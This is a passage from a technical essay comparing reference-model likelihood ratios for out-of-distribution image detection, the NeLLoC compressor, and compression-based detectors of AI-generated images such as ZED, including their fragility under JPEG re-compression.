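| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
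| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.892 | 0.168 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.874 | 0.183 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.483 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.810 | 0.191 | 0.876 | 0.900 |
| Mean of all nine pairs | | 0.857 | 0.532 | 0.870 | 0.862 |

With PNG as the reference, the means were 0.730 for Glow and 0.763 for PixelCNN++. Using Tiny-Glow as the reference also avoids the drop in performance that PNG caused for models trained on SVHN.

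The networks trained on SVHN do best because they learn the most beyond what Tiny-Glow captures. The Glow specialised for SVHN saves about 860 bits per image over Tiny-Glow on house numbers, while the one specialised for CIFAR-10 saves only about 150 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Only these 150 bits mark a typical CIFAR-10 photograph as in-distribution, so even a small error in the reference can hide them.

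### Why the two networks should match

The subtraction of Tiny-PixelCNN from Glow contains such an error. The score splits into two parts:

Glow − Tiny-PixelCNN = (Glow − Tiny-Glow) + (Tiny-Glow − Tiny-PixelCNN)

The first bracket is the matched score. The second is only the number of extra bits Glow needs compared with PixelCNN++, and that number is larger for CIFAR photographs than for house numbers.

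In the opposite mismatch, PixelCNN++ minus Tiny-Glow, the second bracket changes sign. It lowers the scores of CIFAR photographs the most, which helps detect house numbers, and the AUROC of 0.948 is slightly higher than the matched pair's 0.944. This improvement is luck, because it depends on the familiar images being the ones where PixelCNN++ has its largest advantage over Glow.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a fairer test of matching because their local patterns are so similar that neither mismatch favours one set by much. If a score ignores the training set, the AUROCs of the two directions sum to 1. They sum to 1.20 and 1.18 for the matched pairs, and to 1.08 and 1.06 for the mismatched pairs. Matching therefore recovers some information about the training set that a mismatched reference obscures.

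Even the starting weights may matter. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained two Glow networks on CIFAR-100 for equally long, one starting from Tiny-Glow's weights and the other from weights already trained on CIFAR-100. The first was about 6% better at detection. They attribute this to Tiny-Glow also being the reference, so that more of the errors the first network shares with the reference cancel. Another possibility is that the first network benefited from a million extra images.

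The reference model should also be trained on the right kind of data. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this on brain scans, using one type of magnetic resonance image as the familiar set and three other types as OOD. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.533, and the ratio to Tiny-Glow gave 0.683. A reference trained on all four types of scan gave 0.783, but users can't always train a reference on the types of image it will help to flag.

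### Training against the reference

Schirrmeister and colleagues also used the web photographs while training the specialised network. For each web image x, they added the loss

−λ · log σ((log p_general(x) − log p_in(x)) / T)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the specialised network gives the image a much lower probability than Tiny-Glow does. They set λ to 6,000 and T to 1,000. The large T is necessary because the log-probabilities of whole images differ by hundreds or thousands. Without it, σ would be almost exactly 0 or 1 for nearly every image.

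Training a Glow on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny Images raised the likelihood ratio's AUROC from 0.668 to 0.845 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.939 to 0.986 for SVHN. Likelihood alone then detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.955, up from 0.088, so the ratio was hardly needed for SVHN. But a network trained this way is partly a classifier that separates CIFAR-10 from web photographs. CIFAR-100 is also a subset of Tiny Images, so the training outliers came from the same source as that OOD set.

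Those without a suitable broad collection can use a single Glow and score images by the log-likelihood of only the last of its three scales, which encodes object shape. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this gave 0.929 for SVHN, 0.600 for CIFAR-100 and 0.828 for LSUN. That is much better than S with PNG on SVHN (0.754) and about the same on the other two.

### A reference trained on noisy copies

In 2019, Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed a trained reference that needs no outside images. They trained one network on the familiar images and a second, the background model, on randomly perturbed copies of those images.

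As Zhang and colleagues describe the idea, an image x consists of a background part x_b and an independent semantic part x_s, so p(x) = p(x_b) · p(x_s). The perturbations are meant to destroy the semantic part and leave the background statistics intact. If both networks code the background in the same number of bits, it cancels in the ratio and only the semantic part affects the score. For a digit on black, the large black area would cancel and the strokes would remain.

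The noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. With almost no noise, the background model is nearly a copy of the main model, and the ratio is close to 1 for every image. With very heavy noise, the background model gives all images codes of similar length, so subtracting their lengths leaves nearly the same ranking as likelihood alone.

Schirrmeister and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.931 for this method with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the OOD set, while Serrà and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues quote 0.912. Tiny-Glow's 0.939 is only slightly better than either. Schirrmeister and colleagues doubt that a noisy CIFAR-10 represents photographs in general as well as Tiny Images does, and they point out that this was the method's only test on colour images. Zhang and colleagues object that many images don't divide neatly into background and content, since the texture of the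 leaves in a photograph of a forest, for example, is both.

### Dividing a full model by a local one

Zhang and colleagues use a different reference, also trained only on the familiar images. It is their local autoregressive model, in which each pixel depends on 24 neighbours. They assume that the full PixelCNN is a product of a local model and a non-local one:

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

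Here Z is the sum of p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) over all images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This form is called a product of experts. An image has a high probability only if both factors are high, so it needs both plausible textures and a plausible overall arrangement. Averaging the two factors would penalize a single low value less. For example, factors of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a product of 0.09.

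Rearranging the formula gives

p_nonlocal(x) = Z · p_full(x) / p_local(x)

Z is the same for every image, so a detector can rank images by the ratio alone. Images with a low ratio are likely OOD.

Zhang and colleagues present this likelihood interpretation as an advantage over S, but I think S has the same interpretation. There are finitely many 8-bit images, so dividing a model by any reference that gives every image nonzero probability, then rescaling, produces a valid distribution. S with FLIF is therefore the unnormalised log-likelihood of a "non-FLIF" model, with its sign reversed. The choice of reference matters much more than what the ratio is called, and Zhang and colleagues' reference has the advantage of being nearly the same network as the model, trained on the same images.

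Subtracting the local model's bits per dimension from the full model's, using the rates that Zhang and colleagues report, gives an average score of 3.12 − 3.25 = −0.13 for CIFAR-10, 2.13 − 2.13 = 0.00 for SVHN and 3.33 − 3.35 = −0.02 for CelebA. Both OOD sets, SVHN and CelebA, therefore score higher than CIFAR-10, whereas subtracting FLIF's average code lengths instead put CelebA slightly below CIFAR-10.

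The gap of 0.13 for SVHN is half the 0.27 that FLIF gave, yet Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.969 for SVHN and 0.949 for CelebA, so the scores must vary very little within each set. If they follow bell curves of equal width, both AUROCs imply a standard deviation of about 0.05 bits per dimension. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for the full model's likelihood alone, which has an AUROC of 0.113 for SVHN. Image complexity affects the full and local models' likelihoods so similarly that subtracting one from the other removes more than nine-tenths of the spread.

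| Trained on | OOD set | Full model's likelihood alone | Full model divided by local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |

In the paper's comparison, misplaced CIFAR-100 results make the lead over S on faces look larger than it is. S with Glow and FLIF reached 0.863 for CelebA, but with training images as the familiar set, so the true lead is uncertain.

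The tests also leave out the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues excluded CIFAR-100 because it shares classes with CIFAR-10, and they report no result for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where PNG made detection worse. The ratio may also miss images that are unusual only in their texture. If grain lengthens the full and local codes equally, it cancels out like other local features.

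### Choosing the horizon

The horizon h sets how far the local model's context reaches. As h grows, the local model approaches the full one, so the ratio approaches 1 for every image and the score approaches 0. In a 32 × 32 image, a horizon of 31 covers every earlier pixel. At that horizon, two separately trained networks would differ slightly, but only because of randomness in training.

The score shrinks for models trained on FashionMNIST. The table lists the full model's average rate minus the local model's, for clothing and for MNIST digits.

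| Horizon h | Mean score, clothing | Mean score, digits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.15 | +0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.11 | +0.01 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap is largest at h = 1, but 1 isn't necessarily the best choice, because a cruder local model tracks the full model less closely, which probably also spreads out the scores within each set. At h = 0, the local model would use no neighbouring pixels, and dividing by it would no longer cancel the smoothness that makes simple images probable. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs only for h = 3.

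### NeLLoC, a compressor built from the local model

Zhang and colleagues' compressor, NeLLoC (Neural Local Lossless Compressor), combines the local model with an arithmetic coder. The detector above is therefore almost the same as S with NeLLoC in place of FLIF.

NeLLoC comes in three sizes, with 0, 1 or 3 blocks of extra layers. All three use h = 3. The table gives bits per dimension, with FLIF for comparison.

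| Compressor | Size | Trained on | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, about 500 × 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | – | – | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.44 | 4.52 | 3.51 |
| NeLLoC, 0 blocks | 0.49 MB | CIFAR-10 | 3.38 | 2.23 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 3.30 |
| NeLLoC, 3 blocks | 2.75 MB | CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 2.13 | 3.35 | 4.02 | 3.24 |
| NeLLoC, 3 blocks | 2.75 MB | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3.51 | 2.21 | 3.43 | 3.82 | 3.29 |

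Even the half-megabyte version of NeLLoC beats FLIF on every image set. Compression worsens more for much larger neural compressors when the images differ from the training images. HiLLoC, a 156 MB compressor built on a variational autoencoder, comes close to NeLLoC on CIFAR-10 with 3.32 bits per dimension. After the same training, it needs 4.89 for the small ImageNet photographs, while NeLLoC needs 4.02. This fits the explanation that local patterns carry over between image sets and other patterns don't, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

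NeLLoC trained on ImageNet could serve as a reference that is both local and broad. Subtracting its rates from those of the full PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 gives mean scores of −0.39 for CIFAR-10, −0.08 for SVHN and −0.10 for CelebA. The gaps between CIFAR-10 and the other two datasets, 0.31 and 0.29, are more than twice those obtained with the local model trained on CIFAR-10 as the reference. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROCs for this combination, and a reference trained on different images would probably also widen the spread of scores.

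Because NeLLoC needs only nearby pixels, it can compress images of any size and can split a large one into independent patches. Splitting full-size ImageNet photographs into 400 patches each raised the rate of the one-block version only from 3.25 to 3.34 bits per dimension. The main drawback is speed. With arithmetic coding, the largest NeLLoC took about two seconds per 32 × 32 image on a laptop processor. A coder that handles 200 images at once took about 0.1 seconds per image on a desktop processor.

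The later parallel version leaves the rates unchanged, but the pixels it decodes together are scattered, which slows down reading and writing them. Zhang and colleagues therefore shift each row h + 1 places further right than the one above, so that pixels that can be decoded together line up in a column. The time to decode a 1024 × 1024 image with the smallest network fell from 476 seconds to 73. This doesn't help a detector, which already has the whole image and can compute every pixel's probability in one pass without decoding.

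Later coders use much larger networks. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025), for instance, uses a language model to estimate the pixel probabilities and an arithmetic coder to produce the file. Such a coder assigns a probability to every image it can compress, so it could also serve as a reference model.

### A coder of real photographs as a detector of generated images

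In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) use a learned coder to detect images from generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney, treating real photographs as in-distribution and generated images as OOD. Their zero-shot entropy-based detector (ZED) is "zero-shot" because it trains on no generated images.

ZED is based on detectors of machine-written text, which measure how probable a passage is under a language model. The most popular image generators don't supply comparable probabilities for pixels, so Cozzolino and colleagues instead model real photographs with SReC, a lossless compressor that codes an image from coarse to fine.

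1. SReC shrinks the image by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, and repeats this twice more. The smallest version has one pixel for every 64 in the original.
2. It stores the smallest version directly and predicts each larger version from the next smaller one.
3. Within each 2 × 2 block, it predicts three pixels in turn. Each prediction uses the surrounding part of the smaller image and the pixels of the block that it has already coded.
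4. The fourth pixel follows by arithmetic. If the average of the block is 102 and the first three pixels are 100, 104 and 98, the last must be 4 × 102 − 302 = 106.

SReC's context surrounds each block on all sides, unlike the context in PNG or in FLIF's scan order, but it has half the resolution. Blocks don't depend on one another, so the network can process them in parallel. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability distribution over the 256 values, as a mixture of ten bell-shaped curves.

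ZED then corrects for complexity without a second model, since a photograph of a crowd takes more bits than one of a blue sky whether or not the images are real. For each pixel, it computes the actual code length in bits, −log₂ P(x), and the expected code length, which is the entropy of the predicted distribution. The difference, averaged over the image, is the coding cost gap D.

Suppose the coder gives four possible pixel values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The expected code length is 1.75 bits. The first value takes 1 bit, a gap of −0.75, and each of the last two takes 3 bits, a gap of +1.25. When the values really occur with these probabilities, the gaps average to zero in both busy and smooth images. A nonzero average means the predicted probabilities are wrong for this image.

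Generated images differ from real ones mostly in the finest detail. The gap D⁰ at full resolution separates them much better than the gap D¹ at half resolution, and the gap one level further down barely separates them. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore also use the increase Δ = D⁰ − D¹. Images from one generator, GLIDE, mostly had gaps below those of real photographs, so they took fewer bits to encode than the coder's probabilities implied. To catch deviations in both directions, they also tried the absolute values |D⁰| and |Δ|.

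They tested the detector on 30 combinations of generator and real image set, with 29,000 generated and 6,000 real images.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| D⁰ | 0.833 |
| absolute value of D⁰ | 0.864 |
| Δ | 0.888 |
| absolute value of Δ | 0.900 |
| best competing detector | 0.894 |

The competing detector in the last row was trained on both real and generated images. Cozzolino and colleagues report that ZED improves accuracy by more than 3% over earlier detectors, but its lead in AUROC is only 0.006. The stronger argument for ZED is that its best threshold was nearly the same for all six sets of real photographs, while the other detectors' thresholds varied considerably.

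The choice of score still greatly changes individual results. For faces from one early diffusion model, |D⁰| gives 0.252 and Δ 0.938. For GLIDE images compared with uncompressed camera photographs, |D⁰| gives 0.894 and |Δ| only 0.651. Picking the best score from such a comparison requires generated images, so the method still depends on some knowledge of them.

The choice of training photographs also affects how well the coder detects generated images. The supplement to *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compares three collections, each with and without extra JPEG copies. A coder trained on COCO, a set of about 106,000 everyday photographs, worked best on average when its training included JPEG copies. It beat a coder trained on web photographs from LAION even when the real test images came from LAION.

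### Training-free detectors after re-compression

Many test sets store real photographs as JPEG and generated images in a lossless format, so a detector may succeed by recognising JPEG compression. Cozzolino and colleagues argue that ZED doesn't rely on this. With |Δ|, its mean AUROC was between 0.859 and 0.922 for the four sets of real images that had been JPEGs and about 0.89 for the two that had not. But for some generators, the AUROC differed greatly between the two kinds of photograph, and not always in the same direction. For DALL·E 3, it was 0.982 against JPEG photographs and 0.781 against uncompressed ones, while for Stable Diffusion 1.4 it was 0.714 against JPEG and 0.972 against uncompressed.

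This comparison doesn't test the effect of recompressing images, which websites routinely do. Cozzolino and colleagues concede that ZED may be unreliable on heavily compressed or resized images, and they leave a fix to future work.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined re-compression with 800 real photographs and 700 images from seven generators. Zhou and Wang tested two kinds of training-free score other than ZED, which they plan to add. One score passes an image through the compression network of an image generator and measures how much the image changes, on the assumption that generated images change less. The other adds noise to the image and measures how far its features move in a pretrained vision network, on the assumption that the features of real images move less.

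The AUROC of the best version of the first score fell from 0.825 on the original files to 0.776 after JPEG compression at quality 50. Another version appeared to improve, from 0.740 to 0.762. Zhou and Wang traced part of that rise to a difference in file formats: only the real photographs had been JPEGs before the test. When they saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95 before the test compression, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of what remained came from a single generator.

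Compression changed the noise-based score little, but the score's direction depended on the amount of noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the AUROC was 0.534 with very weak noise, 0.405 with moderate noise and 0.149 with strong noise. Glow shows the same kind of reversal on house numbers. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (2025) describes a similar problem in the detectors it compares, which score real images sometimes higher and sometimes lower than generated ones, so no single threshold works.

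Results also drop when the generators change. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026) tested eight existing training-free detectors, not including ZED, on images from 34 generators, and their mean AUROCs ranged from 0.389 to 0.779. Sonoda and Srinivasan's own detector reached 0.881, but they also chose the comparison.

Detectors trained on generated images also have trouble with JPEG. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as JPEG quality drops from 90 to 50, and suggests that compression removes the fine traces these detectors use. FPD, one of the stronger detectors, reached only 74% accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 at quality 50.

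ZED is probably vulnerable for the same reason, since its score relies on the full-resolution detail that JPEG rounds away. A heavily compressed photograph should take fewer bits than the coder's probabilities imply, and because ZED uses the absolute value of that gap, it would flag the photograph as generated. The coder's training included JPEG copies only at qualities of 80 to 100, so it didn't cover quality 50.
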